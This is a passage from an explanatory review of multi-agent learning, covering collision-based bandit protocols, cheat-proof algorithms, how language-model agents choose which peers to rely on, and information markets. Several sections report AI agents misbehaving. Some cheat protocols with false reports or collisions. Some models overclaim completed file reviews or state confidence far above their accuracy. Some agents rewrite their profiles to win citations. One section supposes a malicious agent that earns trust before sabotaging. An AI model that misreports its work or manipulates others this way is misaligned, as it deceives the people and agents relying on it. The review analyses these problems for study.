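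A simple shared rule called Musical Chairs separates the agents. Each picks a channel at random every round until it avoids a collision, then stays on that channel. Two agents on two channels have an even chance of separating each round, so the chance that they are still colliding after ten rounds is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Once separated, they can take turns on the better channel, so each delivers 0.75 messages a round.

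The rule protects an agent less when its partner doesn't follow it. A partner that always uses channel 1 keeps the better channel for itself. A partner that never stops hopping at random is worse, because the agent following the rule stays on the same channel after its first success and then collides half the time.

### Collisions as messages

Agents that run the same algorithm can also use collisions to communicate. In *SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018), the agents first separate with Musical Chairs. They then hop in a fixed pattern, and each agent uses the timing of its collisions to work out how many agents there are and to assign itself a number.

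After that, agents alternate between exploring and reporting. An agent sends a 1 by moving onto the receiver's channel and causing a collision, and a 0 by staying on its own channel. If it has had five successes on some channel, it sends 5 in binary, lowest digit first (1, 0, 1), by colliding, staying away and colliding again.

These reports become useful when there is a third channel, because the agents then have to find the best two. Each exploration phase is twice as long as the last, while each report grows by only one digit. In the eleventh phase, two agents that are still comparing three channels explore for 3,072 rounds and spend 66 rounds on reports. Boursier and Perchet proved that total regret grows about as slowly as it would if one controller ran all the agents. More recent versions need even less communication. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with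 Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm whose limit on communication rises only about 15% between a million rounds and a billion.

Agents can do nearly as well as under a central controller if they all follow the same detailed protocol. Otherwise, they can misread each other's messages. An outside agent that happens to explore the receiver's channel turns a 0 into a 1, and a receiver that starts listening one round late misses the first digit of 1, 0, 1 and may read 5 as 2.

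Boursier and Perchet themselves call it unrealistic to assume that all agents start together. They give an algorithm for agents that arrive at different times and send no messages, but its regret rises much faster as the channels become harder to tell apart. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) lets agents join and leave without notice, but assumes there are always at least twice as many channels as agents.

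### When an agent cheats

An agent that understands the protocol can exploit it by reporting that the best channel is poor, so that the others leave that channel free. The agent can also corrupt other agents' reports by causing collisions, and it won't be identified because the others can't tell who caused a collision. If agents keep the first good channel they find, it can stop exploring early and claim one before the others do.

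*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) looks for algorithms that remove the incentive for such cheating. It shows that the right defence depends on the cheating agent's goal. If the agent is jamming the best channel to do harm, the others should leave that channel. If it wants the channel for itself, they should stay and deny it the reward, because leaving would give it what it wants. Agents from another provider may not reveal which goal they have.

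When agents can measure a channel's quality even during a collision, they don't need to exchange messages. Each agent explores on its own, and they take turns on the good channels so that none gains by being first. The total gain from cheating then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero.

If agents can observe both quality and collisions, they can protect messages by having the receiver send them back. A cheat can turn a 0 into a 1 by causing a collision, but it cannot remove a collision. Suppose it changes 1, 0, 1 into 1, 1, 1. When the receiver sends back 1, 1, 1, the cheat cannot restore the 0, so the sender sees that the message was changed. The agents also discard the highest and lowest reports about each channel, which limits the effect of a single false report.

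When they detect tampering, all the agents punish the group for the rest of the game, since they don't know who is responsible. The punishment has to be chosen with care. Suppose three agents share three channels that work 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. Taking turns gives each (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37 a round. If the two honest agents punish by choosing channels at random, a cheat that stays on the best one earns

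0.9 × (2/3)² = 0.40

and is better off than before. Under Boursier and Perchet's rule, the honest agents each choose the best channel about 57% of the time, and the cheat earns at most 0.9 × 0.43² ≈ 0.16.

They also prove that some situations have no such solution. If an agent sees only its own reward, it cannot distinguish a dead channel from one that a cheat is occupying. An efficient algorithm has to abandon dead channels, so it will also abandon the best channel if a cheat occupies it. A similar problem arises when channels suit some agents better than others, because an agent can behave as if only its favourite channel were useful. For this case, Boursier and Perchet aim for a less ambitious result, in which agents pick channels in a random order. Their algorithm requires the differences between agents to be small.

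These results show that no agent gains much by departing from the protocol when everyone else follows it. That addresses selfishness, but it still depends on a common algorithm. An honest agent with a different protocol would also collide at the wrong moments, and the others could mistake it for a cheat and start a punishment that never ends. Two providers could therefore each deploy a cheat-proof algorithm and still punish each other. To avoid that, they would have to agree on one algorithm, though neither would need to trust the other to follow it.

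### Groups that mix learning algorithms

Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study how much one unusual learner can disrupt a group whose members see only their own actions and rewards. One known algorithm leads such learners to the highest total reward in a broad class of games, as long as they all use it. In this algorithm, each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent almost always repeats its action, and a discontent one chooses at random. When something changes, an agent is more likely to become content if its reward is high. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes a similar method for dividing radio channels.

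Shah and Marden replaced one agent with a simpler one. If the replacement acts at random, the others stay discontent and never settle. If it always takes the same action, the others can settle on a result far from the best. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each, the partner of an agent that always cooperates learns to defect. The partner then earns 0.8 and the cooperator nothing, so the total falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Shah and Marden prove that no algorithm using only an agent's own actions and rewards can withstand such a partner in every game of this class.

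A self-interested agent can profit by running the same algorithm on false rewards. Suppose the first agent enters 0.9 when it really earns 0.8 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0.02 when it earns 0.5 for mutual cooperation. The algorithm now compares

both cooperate: 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52

first agent defects, second cooperates: 0.9 + 0 = 0.9

and leads the pair to the second outcome. The first agent really earns 0.8 a round and its partner nothing. The trick works against any algorithm of this kind that guarantees the highest total, and the partner cannot detect it from its own rewards. Shah and Marden suggest that robust learning may require agents to communicate or coordinate.

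Car charging is a less extreme example. In *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 cars that share one transformer and cost less to charge when solar power is plentiful. Ten used linear Thompson sampling, a bandit method which assumes that a time slot's average payoff stays the same under given conditions. The other ten used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning method that changes a policy in small steps.

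When only six cars could charge at once, the bandit learners quickly found a good schedule, but then their results got worse. The PPO cars had learned which slots the bandit learners preferred and found better compromises between price and crowding. When all 20 cars used the bandit method, their results didn't decline like this, so a provider that tested only its own fleet would have missed the problem.

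However, the PPO cars took about 500 simulated days to overtake the others, and the bandit learners did better when the transformer had medium to high capacity. Forgetting old results sooner would help the bandit learners adapt, but Rate and colleagues point out that these learners need at least a year of data to learn seasonal patterns.

Some mixed groups fail to settle. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a trained Q-learning agent in a pricing game. None of the ten runs settled within 1,000 rounds, whether or not the Q-learning agent kept learning.

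Agents trained with different algorithms can still work well together. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) trained agents independently with PPO, then paired them with an unfamiliar teammate trained with another method. The agents still performed well, apparently because they had learned the task rather than one partner's habits.

Differences in learning speed may even promote cooperation. In simulations of repeated games, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) found that varied learning rates kept a population's strategies diverse for longer, which gave agents that reciprocate more time to spread cooperation. Varied rates helped only if the population already contained such agents.

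## Learning which other agent to rely on

An agent that hands work to other agents has to explore them, because it can learn how good each one is only by giving it something to do. Choosing among them is then a bandit problem in which each agent is an option.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a simple case in which a language model passes each of 50 arithmetic problems, such as 24 × 3, to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answers correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the model doesn't know this. Before each choice, the prompt lists how often the model has used each peer and how often that peer was right. It also includes a note that a peer with very few attempts may be underexplored.

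The researchers ran this test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In most runs, the model gave nearly all the sums to A or nearly all to B. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more than the others in several versions of the test, but it also often settled early, sometimes on the worse peer. Qwen frequently gave almost everything to A even when A was right only 10% of the time. Choi and colleagues attribute this to an overreaction to early results. A preference for the first name on the list seems at least as likely, since a long run of wrong answers from A is hard to overlook.

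Settling on one peer early makes little difference to a model's score in this test. A model that always used B would get five fewer sums right out of 50, on average. Fifty sums are also too few to tell which peer is better. If a model gave each peer 25 sums, B would score higher in about one run in five, and distinguishing a gap of 10 percentage points clearly from luck takes roughly 200 sums per peer. The results are good evidence that these models stop exploring early, but weaker evidence that doing so lowers their scores much in this test.

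### How one bad start can decide a run

The loss can become large over a longer period. Suppose a learner tries each peer once and from then on always uses the one with the higher average. The chance that A fails its first sum and B gets its first sum right is

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

A's average is now 0 and B's is 1. B's average will fall as B makes mistakes, but it can never reach 0, because B has at least one success. A's average stays at 0 because the learner never gives A another sum. In at least 20% of runs, then, the learner uses the worse peer forever. Every sum it gives to B costs 0.1 of a correct answer on average, so over T rounds its expected regret is at least

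0.2 × 0.1 × (T − 1) = 0.02 × (T − 1)

That is about 1 after 50 rounds and 20 after 1,000. Regret that grows in proportion to time like this is called linear.

Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of peers, using an example in which the best peer succeeds 75% of the time and the rest 25%. With two peers, the bad start has probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16 and each later choice loses 0.5, so expected regret is at least (T − 1)/32. The theorem shows that such a situation exists for a learner that follows observed averages, but it doesn't establish how language models choose.

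### A bonus for the peer with fewer trials

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) avoids this trap by adding a bonus to each peer's average:

score = average so far + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of the current round, n is how often the learner has used that peer, and c sets the size of the bonus. Choi and colleagues use c = 1. A peer's bonus shrinks each time the learner uses that peer and grows slowly in rounds when the learner does not.

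Take the bad start again, and suppose B then fails, succeeds and fails, so that it has two successes in four attempts. In round 6 the scores are

A: 0 + √(ln 6 / 1) = 1.34

B: 0.5 + √(ln 6 / 4) = 1.17

The learner goes back to A, even though A failed on its only attempt. If A fails again, its score drops to 0.99 and the learner returns to B for a while.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow this rule when choosing between a peer that succeeded 60% of the time and one that succeeded 40% of the time. The table shows how often the model got stuck with the worse peer, meaning it used that peer in most of the last ten rounds.

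| How the choice was made | Stuck with the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees only the record | 50% | 20.0 |
| Model also gets the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| Model also gets the calculated scores | 0% | 9.9 |
| Program applies UCB directly | 0% | 9.8 |

When the model had only the record, it was as likely to end up with the worse peer as if it had chosen at random. Giving it the formula helped, but it could apply the formula reliably only when a calculator did the arithmetic. A developer can add such a calculator without help from the other agents' providers.

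### How MACE chooses whom to read

Choi and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), a method for learning which agent to rely on that considers the current situation as well as past results. In their main experiments, every agent in a group answers a question, then in each round reads one agent's latest answer and revises its own. A peer that helps with one question may be useless for the next, so its average helpfulness over all past questions can mislead.

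MACE describes each option of reading a peer's answer with a vector x of nine numbers. Three measure how much the peer's latest answer differs from the agent's own, comparing single words, pairs of words and runs of three. Another three measure how much the peer's answer differs from those of the whole group. The last three are the average reward from reading that peer in the past, how far the discussion has progressed, and a constant 1 as a baseline.

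For each peer, an agent keeps nine weights, θ, which turn these numbers into a predicted reward, θ·x. It reads the peer with the highest value of

θ·x + α × √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The second part is again a bonus for uncertainty, and α sets its size. A is a 9-by-9 table that records the kinds of situation in which the agent has already read that peer. It starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a list b of nine numbers starts at zero. After a reading that earns reward r, the agent updates them:

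A ← A + xxᵀ

b ← b + r × x

θ = A⁻¹b

The formulas are easier to follow if x contains only the constant 1. After n readings, A is then 1 + n, b is the total reward so far, and the peer's score is

total reward / (1 + n) + α / √(1 + n)

With α = 1, a peer that has earned 1.5 over three readings scores 1.5/4 + 1/2 = 0.875. A peer the agent has never read scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent tries that one. When the agent uses all nine numbers, a familiar peer can also get a large bonus if its situation is unfamiliar, such as when it suddenly disagrees with everyone.

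The reward depends on how well the agent's own answer scores, from 0 to 1, before and after the reading:

r = ½ × [(new score − old score) + new score]

An agent earns a reward of 1 if it goes from wrong to right, 0.5 if it stays right, 0 if it stays wrong, and −0.5 if it goes from right to wrong. An agent that is usually right earns about 0.5 from almost any peer, so it learns little from its rewards about which peer is best.

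### What the guarantee assumes

Choi and colleagues prove that MACE's expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the expected reward is exactly a weighted sum of the nine numbers and that the right weights never change. It also requires limits on the size of the numbers and weights and on the random noise in the rewards.

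The assumption of fixed weights is hardest to defend when another company supplies the peer, because that company may change its agent without warning. MACE can adjust immediately only to changes that show up in its nine numbers.

In the proof, α is also larger for longer runs, but the researchers tuned it as a fixed number. In the simplified version with α = 1, a good peer that fails its first four tries scores 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. An agent could then stay forever with a peer that earns 0.5, so a fixed bonus makes a permanent mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

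The guarantee is too loose to be useful for runs as short as those in the paper. In one test, four agents each made 297 choices. Even with α set to only 1, the bound is about 550, more than the 445 an agent could lose by making the worst possible choice every time.

### Agents with different information

The first group test used questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from two passages. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one passage, and only two of the ten passages were relevant. The researchers redistributed the passages for every question. The agents had five rounds to read each other's answers. They learned on 300 questions, then the researchers froze what MACE had learned and tested all the methods on another 300.

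The second test replaced the copies with four different models (GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and gave them all the same question. It used hard mathematics problems from Math500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The table shows the group's average result on the second half of each set. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| How agents choose whom to read | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
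|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.342 | 68% | 58% |
| The model decides, seeing the same numbers | 0.300 | 60% | 46% |
| Always the same neighbour | 0.317 | 54% | 45% |
| At random | 0.305 | 58% | 44% |

Choi and colleagues stress that models can do worse when they choose which peers to read than when the peers are picked at random. This was clearest on the first half of HotpotQA, where the models scored 0.281 with their own choices and 0.334 with random ones. On Math500, their own choices beat random ones in both halves. Describing the peers in words instead of numbers made almost no difference.

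On HotpotQA, a peer's identity doesn't predict whether it holds a useful passage for a given question, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly choosing the same peer. Plain UCB, which uses only each peer's average reward, did fairly well while it was still learning, but with its averages frozen it scored 0.292, below random choice. MACE can learn more general patterns, such as that an answer unlike the agent's own is often worth reading. What it learned also helped on a harder set of questions, where it scored 0.199, compared with 0.178 for random choice. Setting MACE's bonus to zero during learning lowered its score on the second half of HotpotQA from 0.342 to 0.241.

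A provider that owned all ten passages could put them in one prompt and avoid the problem. The agents need to explore only if the passages belong to owners who won't pool them, or if the passages are too long for one agent to read.

### GPT-5 and its favourite partner

In the first half of the GPQA test, GPT-5 had to choose its own reading partners 297 times, and it chose the small Qwen model 294 times. Qwen gave the best first answers of GPT-5's three peers, getting 35% of questions right, compared with 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. The choice was therefore not entirely arbitrary, although Choi and colleagues describe this kind of choice as settling on an arbitrary early favourite.

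The order changed once the agents began revising. After one round, Mistral was right 46% of the time and Qwen 24%. But Mistral had probably improved by copying GPT-5, in which case its answers would have given GPT-5 no new information. GPT-5 was right more often than the other three throughout, so it had little to gain from reading their answers. The 294 choices show that GPT-5 hardly tested its peers, but they are weak evidence that this hurt its results.

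MACE mostly helped the weaker models, which learned to read GPT-5. Choi and colleagues write that even GPT-5 benefited, but on the first half of GPQA it finished at 67% with MACE and 71% with random partners, a difference of only four questions. The group's average under MACE was 54%, below the 61% that GPT-5 had scored before reading the other models. A provider that already knew GPT-5 was the strongest could have told the other three models to copy it. Agents from separate providers would have to discover which model was strongest, or believe someone's claim about it.

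### When the peers are alike

Exploration matters less when the peers are similar. Choi and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, which all come from OpenAI and are closer in ability. MACE and the models' own choices led to about the same regret. MACE was still slightly more accurate, at 75% versus 73% in the first half and 77% versus 72% in the second.

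Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B that all saw the same mathematics problem had almost nothing to learn about which neighbour to rely on. In the second half, the group averaged 51% with MACE, 50% when each agent always read the same neighbour and 46% when the models chose. A same-model team therefore avoids this problem if its members also have the same information. The copies tested on HotpotQA shared a model but saw different passages, and poor choices of partner considerably worsened their results.

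### Remembering who was useful

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) tested MACE again in November with newer models. Six copies of a model each received one HotpotQA passage, and the same two copies always held the relevant passages. The table shows scores on the first 40 questions.

| How agents choose whom to read | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
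|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.293 | 0.138 |
| UCB | 0.289 | 0.140 |
| Always the next agent | 0.275 | 0.128 |
| At random | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| The model decides | 0.252 | 0.131 |

MACE had the lowest regret with both models, but plain UCB gave answers that were about as good. This makes sense because here a peer's name indicates whether it has something useful, so an average for each peer is enough. When the models chose peers themselves, they again settled on very few. Gemma did this the most, but it still did no worse than random choice.

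The researchers then saved what each agent had learned about its peers and reused it on 40 new questions. With this memory, agents consulted peers that held relevant passages 4 to 5 percentage points more often, but their answers did not clearly improve. To benefit from finding the right peer, an agent must also be able to tell when to believe it. When a Qwen agent disagreed with the peer it had just read, it adopted that peer's answer only about a quarter of the time, with or without the memory.

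In a test with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues also moved the relevant passages to different agents after the learning phase. Agents with a memory then scored 1.5 points lower than agents that started afresh, compared with a difference of 0.1 points when roles were unchanged. The gap between these two results could be due to chance, but outdated records would be expected to lower scores. A record about an outside agent can become outdated in the same way if that agent loses access to a database.

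### What newer models do

The models that settled early in the first delegation test date from 2025 or before. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, on 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about relying on imperfect partners. They calculated the best choice at every step.

In 15 scenarios, the best first choice has a slightly higher immediate expected cost but reveals something useful for later decisions. In one of them, a planner can reserve routes from two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837 or rely on a single adviser at 1.860. Reserving both tells the planner only whether at least one route worked. If it relies on one adviser instead, it learns whether that adviser is good, and the expected cost over all three decisions falls from 9.282 to 8.681.

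OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the far-sighted choice in all 15 scenarios, and GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 12. Claude Sonnet 5 made it in one scenario and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. So failing to explore is no longer a general weakness of language models, but it is still common in models that companies use.

In seven of these scenarios, the researchers could offer the same information in the form of a paid audit, and Sonnet bought it every time. It also bought tests in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing was not worth the price. Sonnet seems to recognise a chance to learn when the option has a label such as "test", but to miss one that comes as a by-product of ordinary work.

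In these scenarios, the prompt states the rules that govern the partner's performance, so a model can work out the value of a trial. That makes them easier in this respect than working with an unfamiliar agent from another company, which won't come with such rules. The sums test doesn't provide them either.

Judging other agents from an existing track record seems to be easier than building that record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models the history of four peers and asked which was reliable. On GPQA questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right peer more than 85% of the time. Small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

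### What the experiments take for granted

In all the MACE experiments, a program compares each agent's answer with the correct one after every round of the learning phase and calculates the reward. An agent that already had the correct answers would not need to consult anyone, so in practice the reward has to come from something else, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a parcel arrives.

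Much useful work has no such check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can delegate a mathematical proof to an agent it doesn't know because it can verify the result, whereas open-ended research requires a trusted partner or expensive oversight. The paper suggests splitting a task into smaller pieces until each one can be checked. This should work for a program with many small functions, but it is harder to see how it would work for a judgement like whether a company is a good investment.

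MACE also receives a summary of every agent's latest answer before it chooses which answer to read. A single provider can easily compute these summaries for its own agents, but a competing provider that charges for answers has no reason to reveal how its answers differ from everyone else's before anyone has paid.

Finally, the peers have no reason to mislead anyone, because they all try to answer correctly and gain nothing from being chosen. If being chosen earned money, an agent could word its answers unusually to attract readers, since MACE learns to favour answers unlike the reader's own. The next section covers sellers that alter what they present to win business.

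### Asking an agent how good it is

Trials are slow, so a delegating agent might prefer to ask its peers how confident they are. Suppose one agent says it is 90% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another says it is 70% sure and is right 70% of the time. A delegating agent that relies on these statements will pick the worse agent, and it could need nearly 200 graded tasks from each agent to notice the mistake.

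*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports one set of tests in which models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Some Mistral responses contained no confidence figure that a program could read.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence figure, then gave them a chance to withdraw the answer. The figure was a better guide to whether a model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right. That is a problem if another agent then uses the figure as evidence, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns can happen.

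Confident wording can also influence the agent that reads it. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports that expressions of confidence or doubt changed how often models delegated a question instead of answering it themselves, in some cases by more than 60 percentage points. Whether a model switched on a given question had little to do with whether it could answer that question unaided. A message from another company's agent becomes part of the prompt, so its tone could plausibly have a similar effect.

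Competition for work also creates a motive for dishonesty. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that if agents are given work based on the quality they claim, the most dishonest ones will get the most work. A2A and MCP do not adequately distinguish abilities an agent claims from those someone else has confirmed.

*EAIR* (2026) tested a system in which agents bid for a task and rated their own ability. Only one agent had the company policy needed to do the task properly, but the system gave the task to a different agent in 149 of 240 cases. The agents worked for one simulated company, which could have avoided this by recording which agent had the policy.

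Reports of finished work have the same weakness. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review large collections of files. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of these the agent explicitly claimed to have done more than it had. A provider can check its own agent's log to see which files the agent opened, but a customer of another provider may see only the report and a task marked "completed".

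A developer also can't find out which other agents its own agent trusts just by asking it. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire about their trust in a partner. The answers had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with how easily the partner could persuade the models and how willing they were to collaborate with it financially.

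*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests estimating an agent's reliability from how consistently and predictably it has behaved, instead of relying on its own statements. One provider can collect the necessary measurements quickly by pooling its agents' experience. If 40 of its assistants each delegate ten tasks, they produce 400 results, enough to distinguish a peer that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. Forty assistants from different providers would each have only ten results, too few to make that distinction, unless the providers shared them.

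Even a good record may not show whether a failure came from incompetence or malice, as Tomašev and colleagues also note. An incompetent agent may still be useful for easier tasks, but a malicious one may do those well so that it is given a task worth sabotaging.

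## Markets where sellers of information adapt

Unlike the agents in the experiments on choosing which agent to rely on, a seller of information gains from being chosen. It therefore has a reason to adjust its prices, its claims or the information itself to whatever buyers reward. Vidal and Durfee studied this problem in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1998) for a digital library that the University of Michigan was building. Software agents would run the library by trading services with each other. Outside developers could add their own agents, so the designers treated every agent as selfish.

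### Paying before seeing the goods

Suppose a buyer in the library wants a web search. It announces the request, each seller names a price, and the buyer picks one and pays before it sees any results. Nothing forces the seller to return good ones. In Vidal and Durfee's simulation, each buyer valued a purchase at

value = 3 × quality − price

and each seller's cost equalled the quality of what it sold. Sellers could change their prices but not their quality.

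The agents differed in how deeply they modelled each other. A level-0 agent learns only from its own rewards. A level-0 buyer estimates the value of buying at each price, without tracking the seller, and a level-0 seller estimates its profit at each price.

A level-1 agent predicts others from their past behaviour. A level-1 buyer remembers the quality each seller delivered, while a level-1 seller remembers what its rivals bid and which prices buyers accepted. A level-2 seller assumes the other agents are at level 1. It predicts what its rivals will bid and how the buyer will compare the offers, then makes the most profitable bid it expects to win. Buyers don't need level 2, because they see every bid before choosing and supply never runs out.

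Suppose a good seller supplies quality 8, a poor seller supplies quality 2, and both charge 9. The buyer's value is

good seller: 3 × 8 − 9 = 15

poor seller: 3 × 2 − 9 = −3

A level-0 buyer that buys from both sellers equally often learns only that a purchase at 9 is worth 6 on average. If the poor seller charged 3 instead, the buyer would value each purchase from it at 3 × 2 − 3 = 3 and would learn to prefer the higher price. The poor seller therefore does better by charging as much as the good seller, which earns it 7 per sale compared with the good seller's 1.

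A level-1 buyer knows which seller gave it a payoff of 15. Even if the poor seller charged only its cost of 2, the buyer would get only 4 from it, so the good seller could charge up to 19 and keep the sale.

### When deeper modelling paid

Vidal and Durfee tested populations of five buyers and eight sellers and ran each one 100 times for 10,000 auctions. When all the agents were at level 0, prices settled only if every seller offered the same quality. Otherwise prices kept moving and the sellers of better goods lost money. The average price rose at first as more sellers offered poor quality, apparently because buyers had learned to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

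| Buyers | Sellers | Result of deeper modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | One at level 1, the rest at level 0 | The level-1 seller won more often, unless all sellers offered the same quality |
| Level 0 | Several at level 1 | With more than four at level 1, a similar level-0 seller earned more |
| Level 1 | One at level 1, the rest at level 0 | The level-1 seller earned less than a level-0 seller with the same quality |
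| Level 1 | One at level 2, the rest at level 1 | The level-2 seller won most sales, unless its quality was lower by more than one unit |

In the third row, the level-1 seller lost money because it wrongly modeled buyers as ignoring who had sold them what. It therefore charged more than its level-0 rival, and the buyers noticed. The level-2 seller's success is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters gave it perfect models of the other agents.

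The limit on the level-2 seller follows from the payoffs. One unit of quality is worth 3 to the buyer but costs the seller 1. A seller whose quality is one unit lower must charge at least 3 less than its rival, though its costs are only 1 lower. It profits only if the rival charges more than 2 above its own cost.

A level-1 seller's advantage over level-0 sellers grew with volatility, the share of auctions in which the price changed. The level-1 seller could see rivals' bids directly, so it adapted faster than level-0 sellers, which had to try out each price. A developer could measure volatility before building a more complex agent. But the size of the advantage also depended on the levels of the other agents, which competing developers have no reason to reveal.

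### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents the general formal treatment of such nested models, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP). In an ordinary POMDP, an agent that can't see the whole state of the world assigns a probability to each possible state. In an I-POMDP, it assigns a probability to each combination of a state and a model of the other agent. A model can be a simple rule, such as choosing at random, or a full description of the other agent's goals and beliefs, including its beliefs about the first agent.

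Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. On a final turn, an agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure, because at 90% the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening. A growl comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time, so two growls from the same side make the agent 97% sure. But if a second player opened a door between the growls, the tiger may have moved, so the first growl is worthless and the agent is only 85% sure. The agent therefore has to estimate whether the other player had heard enough to open a door.

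After each turn, the agent uses every model to predict what the other player did, what that player then observed and how its beliefs changed. The agent then gives more weight to the models that best explain its own observations.

The cost grows quickly because each model of a planning agent is itself a planning problem. If an agent considers M models at every level, reasoning to level l means solving on the order of

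M^l ordinary planning problems

With ten models, that is about 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Randomly sampling the possibilities reduces the computation at each level, but *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) found that the total still grows exponentially with depth. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) makes this growth linear by predicting the other agent as if that agent could see the whole state.

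The framework assumes that agents cannot inspect or directly change each other's models, as is usual in a multi-provider system. A single provider can often look up another agent's instructions instead of doing the calculation. An agent that reasons to a fixed level, even a deep one, can still fail to predict an agent that reasons further.

### Websites that rewrite their profiles

Sellers in the Michigan simulation could adapt only their prices. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers that adapt how they describe themselves. Its simulation, WildRegistry, contains 100 real websites, each with a content agent that searches the site's documents. A user's agent reads a profile of up to 75 words for each website, chooses a few websites to query and cites some of the documents they return. Like the library's buyers, it has to choose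 before seeing what it will get.

Guo and colleagues replayed 4,675 real search requests over 60 days of activity. Ten content agents could rewrite their profiles after each day, while the other 90 profiles and all the documents stayed the same. Each of the ten saw only the requests sent to its own website, the documents it returned and whether the user's agent cited them. It did not see rivals' profiles or how the user's agent made its choices. It could use this record to choose up to eight topics to advertise at the start of its profile. The user's agent chose where to send each request using only the profiles, and kept no record of past results.

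The ten adaptive websites gained 48.6% more exposure, measured as their share of citations, with higher positions counting more. Selection quality ended 1.25 points below the market's score of 51.91 out of 100 with fixed profiles. The score compares the relevance of the first five websites chosen with that of the best possible choice.

The loss occurs because a content agent gains from any citation, however relevant the document is. Suppose 10% of the citation weight in an answer moves from a document with a relevance grade of 3 to one with a grade of 1. The second website gains 0.1 in exposure, while the answer's relevance changes by

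0.1 × (1 − 3) = −0.2

In the first third of the run, content agents changed their advertised topics on 38.9% of the occasions when they could, but in the last 20 days they did so on only 2.5%. By then they had settled on their profiles, but the market had not corrected itself. The profiles still included topics on which the agents' websites had never delivered anything useful.

Rewriting profiles raised exposure substantially only when content agents learned from feedback. In a 30-day comparison, four fixed styles of promotion, such as adding keywords or claiming authority, produced exposure of at most 4.23 per 100 requests, compared with 4.17 for unchanged profiles. Content agents that learned from their own records reached 5.19.

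The websites had different information and interests, but all the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4-Flash. When Guo and colleagues used the small Qwen3-4B model instead, rewriting did not lower selection quality.

### Giving both sides better evidence

Guo and colleagues propose Delivery-Evidence Credit (DEC), a rule that uses records of what each website has delivered to decide which one gets the next opportunity. One part of the rule, Credit, looks for past requests similar to the new one. If the user's agent cited a website's document for one of those requests, and the document's title fits the new request, Credit adds a note about the document to the website's profile.

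The other part, Withhold, applies to websites that have changed their profiles. If the user's agent has chosen such a website at least twice for similar requests and never cited it, Withhold removes it from the current selection. Withhold can give one freed place to the next website on the list that has delivered before. For example, on a request about how fjords form, Withhold removed WordHippo, a word-reference site whose documents the agent had not cited on four similar requests. ScienceDirect took its place and supplied an article on fjords that the answer cited.

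| Market | Selection quality | Exposure of the ten adaptive websites |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Adaptive profiles | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Adaptive profiles with Withhold | 50.87 | 7.14 |
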